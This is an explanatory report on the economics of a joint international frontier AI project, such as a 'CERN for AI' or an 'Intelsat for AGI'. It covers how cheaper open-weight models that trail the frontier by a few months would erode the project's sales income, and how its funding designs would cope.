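# Cheap near-frontier AI and the funding of a joint international frontier project

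## What a joint frontier project is and how it would be paid for

A joint frontier project is a programme, owned or overseen by several governments, to build artificial intelligence (AI) at or near the highest level of capability. Politicians and researchers have proposed such projects under several names. In Europe the usual name is "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. Others speak of an "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network in the 1960s. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. One common motive for the proposals is that the most advanced AI has become too expensive for most countries to develop alone. Another is that many governments would rather not depend on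 a few American and Chinese companies for it. Some proposers also hope that one supervised project could replace a race between companies or countries.

No joint frontier project yet operates at the scale its advocates want. The closest is EFAI, a non-profit research laboratory that seven European countries launched in Paris in early December 2026. It combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start in the second quarter of 2027.

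Under most of the larger proposals, the project would recover part of its cost by selling access to its models. Outside developers publish cheaper models that trail the best by some months and can already do much of the work that customers pay for. The question is how these models would affect the project's income, and how the project and its member governments would respond.

### Terms and the chain of consequences

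A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it with a very large computation that sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. A near-frontier model can do what frontier models could do some months earlier. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware, subject to the licence. The best open-weight models are near-frontier, but a company can also sell a near-frontier model and keep its parameters secret.

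Analysts measure the distance between open-weight models and the frontier in two ways. The time lag is the number of months between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and an open-weight model matching it. The capability gap is the difference in measured capability between the best model and the best open-weight model on the same day. If progress speeds up, the capability gap grows even if the time lag stays constant at, say, six months. Developers can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

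The economics depend on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, while the printing bill grows with every copy. Similarly, the serving cost, which is the cost of running a trained model for its users, grows with use. A company that downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it pays only the serving cost, because somebody else paid for the training.

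Commoditization would be a problem for the project. It makes rival products interchangeable, so their price falls towards the cost of supply. For a downloaded model, that cost is little more than the cost of serving it. A joint project that had to sell at that price could cover its electricity and its share of the servers, but would have nothing left for development. The project's protection is the frontier premium, the amount a customer will pay for the best model above the price of a good-enough substitute. Customers can shrink this premium while still using the best model through routing, which means sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it and keeping the expensive one for the hardest tasks.

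These pieces form a chain of events that the rest of the argument follows. Cheap models catch up with the frontier and give customers a usable substitute. Prices fall, and some customers leave or move most of their work elsewhere. The project's income drops below what its budget assumed, and the member governments have to reconsider how much they will pay. If they do not make up the difference, the project's managers can try to win customers back by quickly building a better model, or they can take on a narrower role that costs less. Any step in this chain can fail to happen. A quick catch-up does little damage if customers still pay a large premium for the best model, and losing customers matters little if the governments never counted on their revenue. No joint project sells anything yet, so evidence for the early steps has to come from AI companies, and evidence for the later ones from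 economic theory and older joint ventures between states.

### What a place at the frontier costs

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contains the most careful public projection of frontier AI costs. It starts from the $480 million cost of training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 and multiplies by 2.4 each year, the historical growth rate for the largest training runs. That gives about $1.1 billion for a leading run in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. For a leading cluster, the linked chips used for such runs, it starts from $3 billion in 2025 and multiplies by 1.9 each year, which gives $20.6 billion in 2028.

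These figures cover one training run and one cluster, not the full cost of being a frontier developer. A leading company may undertake several such projects in a year, and it also pays for experiments, failed attempts and staff, whose salaries are not in the training figure. Adding the two figures together would count some hardware twice, because the cost of a run already includes a share of it. The memo repeats a warning from Epoch AI, the research group behind much of the data, that the method has significant limitations.

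Other forecasts are higher, some much higher. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield estimates that each generation of frontier model costs roughly ten times the one before, and that the cluster costs roughly ten times the training run. Abecassis and colleagues put dates on that forecast, with a leading run costing $1–10 billion by 2028 and $10–100 billion by 2030. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher who has drafted a treaty for a joint project, expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if computing trends hold.

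These figures differ enough to change the whole funding problem. If costs kept growing at 2.4 times a year, the Blueprint's $6.6 billion for 2028 would reach about $38 billion in 2030, and MacAskill's $1 trillion run would cost about 26 times that. The trillion is also ten times the top of Belfield's range for a run, but it matches the top of Belfield's range for a cluster, so it may be better read as the price of the hardware. MacAskill mentions the number in passing and does not derive it, so it is safer to treat it as an upper scenario. Even the low projection leaves EFAI far behind, since €1 billion would buy about one leading run at the 2026 price and roughly a sixth of one at the 2028 price.

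### Who pays, who buys and what members get back

The designs differ most in how much of the cost customers are supposed to cover, so this section describes them in that order, starting with the one that needs the least government money.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would have one or more companies do the work and sell shares to almost everybody. In his example, a listed American firm called "AGI Corp" raises money from individuals around the world, investment funds and state-owned sovereign wealth funds. All shares earn the same profit, but they may carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and only certain buyers, such as citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, can buy the shares with more votes. A cap of perhaps 20% would limit each country's holdings. This arrangement stretches the definition of a joint frontier project,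 since governments take part as shareholders and regulators while the company decides what to sell, to whom and at what price. Bostrom sees an advantage in the model not needing massive government funding.

Investors pay at the start and expect to be repaid with money from customers. Bostrom considers a version with a single company, in which cooperating governments could hold back its competitors, for instance by restricting their access to advanced chips. In the version with several companies, Bostrom accepts that competition may remove a substantial part of the potential profits, and counts this in the model's favour because the gains then spread more widely. That may well be fairer, but it would also reduce the income of a venture that has promised its shareholders a return.

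MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" also uses shares but puts governments in charge of them. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the semiconductor industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 23% would go on sale in stages to later members, including companies. Forethought's draft treaty reserves the last 10% for countries "in good standing", with half split equally among them and half allocated by population.

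The founders invest in proportion to their equity, while countries in good standing appear to receive their shares free. If all the paid-for shares sold at one price, the United States would put up about 58% of the capital, the other founders 17% and later buyers 26%. For a run costing $1 trillion, the United States would contribute close to $580 billion and the eight other founders about $21 billion each on average. At the Blueprint's price for 2028, the American contribution to a single run would be under $4 billion. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in the real Intelsat, whose members invested capital, paid charges for use and received returns.

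Votes are allocated by equity, but only countries can vote. Most matters need a simple majority, which lets the United States decide them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's summary of the plan, the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its parameters and whether to hand the commercial rights to a private company, all of which directly affect revenue. A project under pressure from a cheap rival could not put a new model on the market until that supermajority had agreed.

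Members receive profits in proportion to their investment, along with influence over decisions and the right to buy the best chips. Non-members in good standing can buy access to the project's models through an API and also receive a fraction of the profits. An API lets software send requests to a model running on somebody else's computers. To stay in good standing, a country must not train frontier models without permission or commit cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Countries that break these rules lose all AI-related trade with the others.

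These rules would protect the project's market by treaty. Bostrom's single-company version could offer similar protection, for instance if the host government licensed only the chosen company, but MacAskill's plan makes the protection a condition of membership and of trade. The protection still has gaps. Forethought's draft treaty requires approval for training runs that use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a developer who reaches near-frontier performance with less computation, through better methods or distillation, would not need approval. The draft allows the project to lower the threshold as methods improve. But the project could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and a large country that refused to join could keep publishing new ones. Members might refuse to trade with that country, but it is harder to keep downloaded files from crossing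 a border than chips.

Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. In that programme, the size of a country's contribution helps determine how much technology it receives, whether its firms can bid for subcontracts and how early it gets access. The governments that pay are therefore also the first users. Belfield expects them to borrow the money, which would spread the debt among several countries, and to bring in companies and large investors, who already see a financial return in frontier AI. Because these private partners want that return, the budget would again depend partly on outside customers. Belfield does not specify how much those customers would have to contribute.

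The Blueprint addresses what it calls "AI bridge powers", middle-sized economies that have researchers and computing capacity but lack the scale to stay at the frontier individually. They would pool money, computing, staff and data. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that licensing rights and access could grow with each member's contribution. They leave open whether the partnership would license its models, serve them centrally or release them to everyone, but assume licensing for illustration. Members would benefit mainly from using the models, with guaranteed and cheap access for domestic firms, and the memo stresses that the partnership would have no obligation to chase short-term profit or market share.

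Cheap access at home conflicts somewhat with earning a substantial income from licences. Member states' own firms and public bodies are the customers most likely to choose a joint European or allied model. If the partnership promises them low prices, it has to earn its margin from foreign customers, who have less reason to prefer the model.

Some of the hardware the Blueprint relies on is meant to earn a commercial return. Abecassis and colleagues count on five European "AI gigafactories", very large data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, by 2027. In July 2026 the European Commission was inviting bids for seven, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). It offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. If it succeeds, those investors will have supplied two thirds of the capital and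 will expect a profit, so a joint project that uses these sites will have to pay a commercial rent or find a government to pay it.

A body modelled on the real CERN relies least on sales. It gets most of its money from assessed contributions, which each member government owes under an agreed formula regardless of what the project sells. CERN has 25 member states and an annual budget of about 1.3 billion Swiss francs. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* points out that its funding is stable and long-term because a treaty binds it. In return, members get research, trained people and a share in the discoveries, and no customer could upset the project's finances by leaving.

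*CERN for AI*, a 2024 proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates that the institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or about eight times CERN's annual budget. *Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up published by the International Center for Future Generations in early 2025, assigns about €25 billion of that to data centres and sets out where the money might come from. The European Union, national governments and private partners would supply most of the money in advance. The institution could also earn income from companies that sponsor research programmes, from licensing its models and from renting out spare computing power. The think tank describes this income as less predictable and advises conservative budgeting.

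Under the licensing plan, the institution would license its models to trusted companies, which would run them for customers. The plan faces unusually direct competition from open-weight models, because a company could download one for free instead of paying for a licence. The fee can therefore be no larger than the extra price the company's customers will pay for the institution's model. Income from renting out spare computers depends less on how good the models are, but it falls whenever the institution needs the computers itself.

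The initial funding would also run out quickly. The International Center for Future Generations estimates that AI chips last about four years, so the institution would have to replace them, its largest expense, soon after its first funding period ended. The think tank recommends long commitments and cites the physics laboratory CERN, whose members promise at least seven years of funding. A seven-year promise would cover one replacement of the chips if governments had agreed to the full cost and not only to the first three years.

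### The sales share

These designs differ mainly in their sales share, the fraction of the project's budget that must come from customers rather than governments. Suppose the yearly development budget is B and the sales share is s. Sales income here means income after subtracting serving costs, since the project no longer has to serve customers who leave. If that income falls by a fraction d, the budget is short by s × d × B. Governments were already paying (1 − s) × B, so to cover the shortfall they must raise their contributions by the fraction s × d / (1 − s).

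When sales income falls, governments have to contribute more, and the percentage increase grows faster than the share of the budget that came from sales. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that half the sales income disappears. With a sales share of 10%, governments have to pay about 6% more, which a finance ministry might absorb without a debate. At 50%, they have to pay half as much again. At 80%, their contributions must triple, from a fifth of the budget to three fifths. The same fall in prices could therefore cause a political crisis for a project that relies heavily on sales but only a nuisance for one that doesn't.

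If a joint project is funded by shareholders instead of government contributions, nobody owes it further payments, so weak sales first reduce the return on existing shares and then the price of new ones. Intelsat for AGI proposes selling part of the project's equity in stages to finance successive training runs. A year of weak sales would therefore reduce what the next share sale raises, just as the project needed money for a more expensive run. The founding governments could buy the unsold shares, but this would turn a commercial investment into something close to a subsidy.

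None of the proposals gives a percentage for its sales share, so the last column below is an interpretation of their funding rules as they would apply to a project that has been running for some years.

| Design | Who pays at the start | Customers | What members or investors get back | Likely sales share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide, with possible subsidies | Anyone the company chooses to sell to | Profits and votes | Nearly all |
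| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Founding governments, later also other states and companies | Members and countries in good standing | Profits, chips, and votes for countries | Most, if investors are to earn a return |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Governments, mostly by borrowing, and companies | Member governments first, then probably the market | Access, technology and subcontracts | Open, larger if private partners carry more of the cost |
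| Abecassis and colleagues' Blueprint | Member governments, in money and in kind | Domestic firms and public bodies, perhaps foreign licensees | Guaranteed cheap access and a share of licensing rights | Undecided, zero if the models are free |
| International Center for Future Generations' CERN for AI | The EU, governments and private partners | Companies that license models or rent computers | Research, applications and possibly revenue | A minority |
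| A body on the pattern of the real CERN | Member governments, by formula | None that the budget depends on | Research and training | Close to none |

The forecasts needed to fill in that column are missing. Forethought's plan divides up the profits in some detail without estimating how large they would be. The Blueprint projects costs to 2028 but not licence income, and the funding chapter of *Building CERN for AI* lists its variable sources without amounts. Bostrom discusses profits in general terms and leaves their size to investors. These proposals could have given a range, with an assumption about the price of the nearest substitute, even though it would be unreasonable to expect a precise forecast for a product that nobody has built. Without a range, a government cannot tell whether it is being asked for a loan, an investment or a permanent contribution.

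### Leading the frontier and approaching it

Cheap models matter differently to a project that leads the frontier than to one that only comes near it. Intelsat for AGI is meant to lead, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place, mainly so that it is far enough ahead to slow down when safety requires it. Abecassis and colleagues want models that are competitive with the frontier, but add that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful. The International Center for Future Generations wants an institution that can eventually work on the most advanced systems, even if it does not do so at first.

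Let L be the number of months by which open-weight models trail the frontier, and P the number of months by which the project trails it. The project then has L − P months in which it can charge a premium for capabilities that no free model offers. If the project leads the frontier, P is zero and it has the full L months. If open-weight models are six months behind and the project is four months behind, it has two months. If the lag of open-weight models is only three months, a free equivalent arrives before the project's model. Both lags are realistic enough to appear in the Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which describes open models as more than six months behind and, for certain capabilities, only three.

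The leader is in a better position, but its advantage lasts only one generation of models. It must earn back the cost of each training run in those months, then pay for a larger run to create its next advantage. Cheap competition would reduce its earnings by shortening that period and by leading customers to use the best model for fewer tasks.

A project that only approaches the frontier spends less than one at the frontier, and might spend much less if the lowest cost projections are right. But it can hardly charge for superior capability, since a free model will usually be about as good. Its customers would have to pay for other things, such as a guarantee that no foreign government can cut off the service, or the reliability that a hospital or ministry needs before it hands over sensitive work. The Blueprint's case that demand for reliable AI is unmet depends on such buyers. Many are public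 bodies, so their payments would come from the same national budgets as the members' contributions, even if the accounts record them as sales.

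## How quickly cheap models catch up and who pays to build them

How long a joint project could charge a premium depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to ten. Much of that spread exists because researchers use different tests and define catching up differently.

### From test scores to months

Researchers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it, and few models have been scored on every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI, addresses both problems by fitting one statistical model to the scores from many benchmarks. This gives each AI model a single score, so models can be compared even if they weren't run on the same tests.

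The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body known as CAISI, uses a method of the same general kind and has published its formula, which comes from the statistics of exams. Each AI model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and each additional 400 points of capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's April 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 800. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the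 time.

ECI points follow a different scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same month, scores 159.4, a capability gap of about 8 points. The time lag is counted from the date when the frontier reached Kimi's level. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so the frontier had passed Kimi's level by then. The lag on 28 May 2026 was therefore at least six months, if the scores are taken at face value.

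Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of the lag is shorter, averaging four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as level with an older frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations. When they required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months. The average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

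Epoch compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to close. Four months is therefore a generous figure for the open models, because it counts from when they might have been level with the frontier. They were probably level with it at about six months, which is the better estimate.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. That average covered almost three years, starting in January 2023, while the newer one covers only five months, so the one-month difference is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

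The newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag, and Epoch's daily average is closer to what a seller of frontier models would experience.

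Raschka also measured the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the frontier. That lag matters for a project whose members distrust Chinese software. If the project trailed the frontier by two months, it would have about one month before a free Kimi model matched its own, but nearly four months with customers who would accept only an American substitute.

### What the tests leave out

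Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on closely similar tasks, without improving its other work as much. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with models about two months old. CAISI committed to its tests, some of them not public, before seeing the results, and found a lag of about eight months. On a well-known public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%.

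CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same pattern in a model from another Chinese company. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, but was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored about 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

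*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, offers a broader comparison that suggests how large this effect is. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open one to pass each threshold. The lag was 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Some of the difference may be due to hosting, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. However, CAISI ran the models on its own servers, and its results point in the same direction.

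Long tasks are harder to measure, and open models seem to do worse on them. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that open models were 4–7 months behind the frontier at breaking into computer systems, down from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks.

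Later cyber tests also put the lag towards the long end. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the frontier of six to seven months earlier. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and placed it significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag outside cyber, of about seven months, in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

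None of these tests includes models that companies have built but not released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. The paper puts the delay for Claude Fable at 114 days, if Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February. The leading developers are therefore further ahead of their followers than the tests show, by roughly the length of such a delay. Customers can't buy unreleased models, so these models affect the project's sales mainly as a threat. A company with a stronger model in reserve can release it as soon as a rival starts taking its customers.

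All the published lags also measure only how old a frontier model was when today's best open model matched it. A project about to pay for a training run needs to know how long its next model will stay ahead, which no benchmark can show. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

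Researchers also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. It took about eight and a half months in the era of reasoning models, which began in September 2024, and about five to six months in the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. They conclude that the time halves with each era. The LessWrong analysis, which uses many more comparisons, finds that the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. Three eras are very few data points, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the eras and the benchmarks. They also still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite. A project's planners would do better to assume a lag of three to eight months, depending on the work,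 than to rely on either trend.

### How followers catch up with less computing power

The companies behind open models have far fewer chips than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Yet open models come close to the leaders' in performance. In Epoch's May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, with an estimated 86 times less training computation. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative and thinks the model was inefficient for its size, so this is an extreme case. GPT-5, which scores a little higher than Kimi K2.5, used about 11 times as much training computation as Kimi.

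Followers catch up quickly partly because they can copy methods. Once a leader shows that something works, others know it is worth trying, and they can learn how to do it from papers, gossip and by hiring the people who did it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch doubts that copying makes up for having a tenth of the computing power, partly because leaders copy too, especially from rivals who publish everything. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy complete training methods.

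Copying also takes time. Epoch assumes that a new training run might last three months, so a follower who understood a new model on its release day would still be three months behind. Moonshot matched Claude Fable 5.1 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in only 64 days. Either it started work before Fable 5.1 came out, or it did not need a full new run.

The second possibility is realistic because much recent progress comes from post-training, the further training that turns a general base model into one that can carry out tasks. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from post-training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. A follower that can improve an existing base model this way avoids the largest single computation and some of the wait.

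Followers also invent methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed widely used techniques for making models cheaper to train and run. A shortage of computing power pushes such companies to try risky ideas that use less of it, while a leader with a billion-dollar training run at stake may prefer methods it trusts. But Epoch expects the leaders to find new methods at least as fast as followers, because they can afford more experiments and higher salaries.

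More computing power would be the most direct way to catch up, but it is the hardest to get. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of American export controls and China's difficulty in making advanced chips. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad through cloud services. The leaders are also raising their spending quickly. Epoch's *Our latest work* estimates Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold each year. To keep spending a tenth as much, a follower would need an annual budget of about $4 billion now and $16 billion in a year's time.

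Epoch considers distillation, which means training on a leader's outputs, the most convincing explanation for how followers keep up. It guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage "several times" but doesn't remove it. The data are cheap. Around 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. At an assumed $50 per million tokens, those amounts would cost $200,000 and $5 million, compared with the Blueprint's figure of $1.1 billion for a leading training run in 2026.

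Distillation has limits, though, and smaller models learn less from it. In a hard mathematics competition, R1 solved 80% of the problems, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 73% and one with 1.5 billion solved 29%. Distilled models also tend to do better on the benchmarks their makers had in mind than on other tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain Kimi's weakness in hacking, but that is only a hypothesis. A model that has to act reliably over many steps also usually needs large-scale training by trial and error, which a follower must pay for itself.

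Researchers don't agree on how much each of these routes contributes to the catch-up. Cloutier and colleagues give more weight than Epoch to reverse engineering, and think every advance leaks out eventually. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions the more basic assumption that training becomes exponentially more efficient as methods improve. It describes many savings as one-off optimisations with limited potential, and counts distillation among the data improvements that have had important effects. If that is right, followers depend more on the leaders' outputs than the usual account suggests, and the leaders have more control over how long followers take to catch up.

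This control would be expensive for a joint project. Any customer who can send the model questions can also collect its answers for training. Offering the best model only to trusted buyers would slow imitators, but it would also cut the sales meant to pay for the model. The effect on the project's pace depends partly on which route its followers rely on.

### What open models cost to use

A developer that keeps its model's parameters secret controls who can sell the model. Once it publishes them under a permissive licence, any company with suitable chips can offer the same model. GLM-5.2, for instance, has the MIT licence, which allows commercial use without payment. Customers can switch hosts by changing little more than an address in their software, so a host that charges well above its serving cost can expect another to undercut it. Competition should therefore push the price down to that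 cost plus a normal profit.

Hosting is already a large business. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that went through OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. Hosts differ in speed, reliability and, as the LessWrong analysis warns, sometimes in how well they run the model. A host that does better on these can charge somewhat more, but it cannot charge for the model itself. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year, so some customers will not need a host.

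Prices support this only in part. CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro that did not cost much more per token, and found one, OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.4 mini. These were the developers' list prices per million tokens in spring 2026:

| Model | New input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

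On seven benchmarks, the open model cost between 53% less and 41% more than the closed model to solve the same tasks, and it was cheaper on five. Prices for new and repeated input partly explain the spread. Repeated input is text the model has recently processed, which the seller can keep in memory and charge less for. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as the closed model's seller for new input but only a fifth as much for repeated input. The closed model may therefore be cheaper for someone who submits a long document once, while the open model will be much cheaper for an agent that rereads its own notes hundreds of times.

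AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 were of the second kind, and the models differed widely in cost. At list prices, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At DeepSeek's spring rates, 100 million tokens would have cost at least $1.45, even if all of them were repeated input, so the company had apparently lowered its price since then. AISI also compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28.

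An open model can cost slightly more than a closed one of similar ability, about half as much, or a small fraction as much. The $46 for GLM-5.2 is Z.ai's own price, and other hosts are free to charge less. Frontier companies also sell small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 mini, so a joint project would face low prices for ordinary work even if nobody published another open model.

### Who pays for models that anyone can copy

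The price of an open model does not cover the cost of training it, so someone has to fund the training another way. How long these models take to catch up with the frontier depends on whether that funding continues.

Chip sellers have the simplest reason to pay for cheap models, since every additional model creates demand for the hardware to run it. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, develops its own open models, called Nemotron. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter backing open-weight AI in July 2026. Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, they signed over the following weekend, while Anthropic did not. Axios attributes such positions to how each company makes money, and notes that more open models could reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic.

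Other sponsors earn from products that become more useful when AI is cheap. Amazon rents out cloud computers, so a free model can bring it customers for servers. Meta earns from social networks and advertising, and Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, points to Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 essay on Llama as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta released its models. Such sponsors can change course quickly. By April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing its next model as a closed one, and it then said that it would "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

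Chinese start-ups release their models openly to win users and a reputation abroad, and they need investors to cover their costs in the meantime. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, and a training run at a tenth of the price of a leading one would have used up all of it. The company could still raise money easily for a time. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI. At that price, selling new shares worth 1% of the company would raise $650 million, about six times its 2025 revenue. Start-ups can raise money this way only while shareholders expect large profits later, and a company that gives away its best product will eventually have to show them where those profits will come from.

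Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, thinks that these arrangements will fail one after another. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he argues that the cost of a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions, while companies can earn more and more by keeping their best models closed. He therefore expects companies to keep publishing small models, but fewer to publish anything near the frontier. He also expects Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu to show signs of financial trouble within years if they keep their current strategy. Nvidia might pull back because its models compete with its biggest customers, because those customers start making their own chips, or because it decides to keep a very powerful model for itself.

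Meanwhile more businesses will depend on open models and will want to be sure of getting the next one. Lambert expects them to pool their money, each paying perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost in return for early access and a say in the design. This consortium would resemble the joint frontier project but be privately funded. Lambert's instinct is that the consortium would fail, because training a good model requires a single focus and a consortium has to please all its members. A reader commenting on the essay adds that members would keep their best ideas to themselves and compete on what they built on top of the shared model.

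Events since then suggest that the squeeze Lambert forecast has not come yet. Moonshot published Kimi K3 and then K3.1 Pro, and Amazon released Ergo's parameters on 1 December 2026. So far, when one sponsor has hesitated, another has appeared, often with a different reason for paying. This doesn't refute the forecast, which covers several years. But a joint project could not safely budget on the assumption that free models will stop being released. That would happen only if every capable sponsor stopped, across several countries and industries, because any one that continued could supply all the hosts.

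However, the new sponsors may be slower than the old ones. Ergo arrived almost six months behind the frontier, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing and Amazon kept releasing models with Ergo's lag, the gap would roughly double. If everyone stopped publishing, customers could still use the last free model at serving cost, so the project would gain pricing power only gradually, as that model fell further behind the frontier.

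## What a cheap substitute does to the price of the best model

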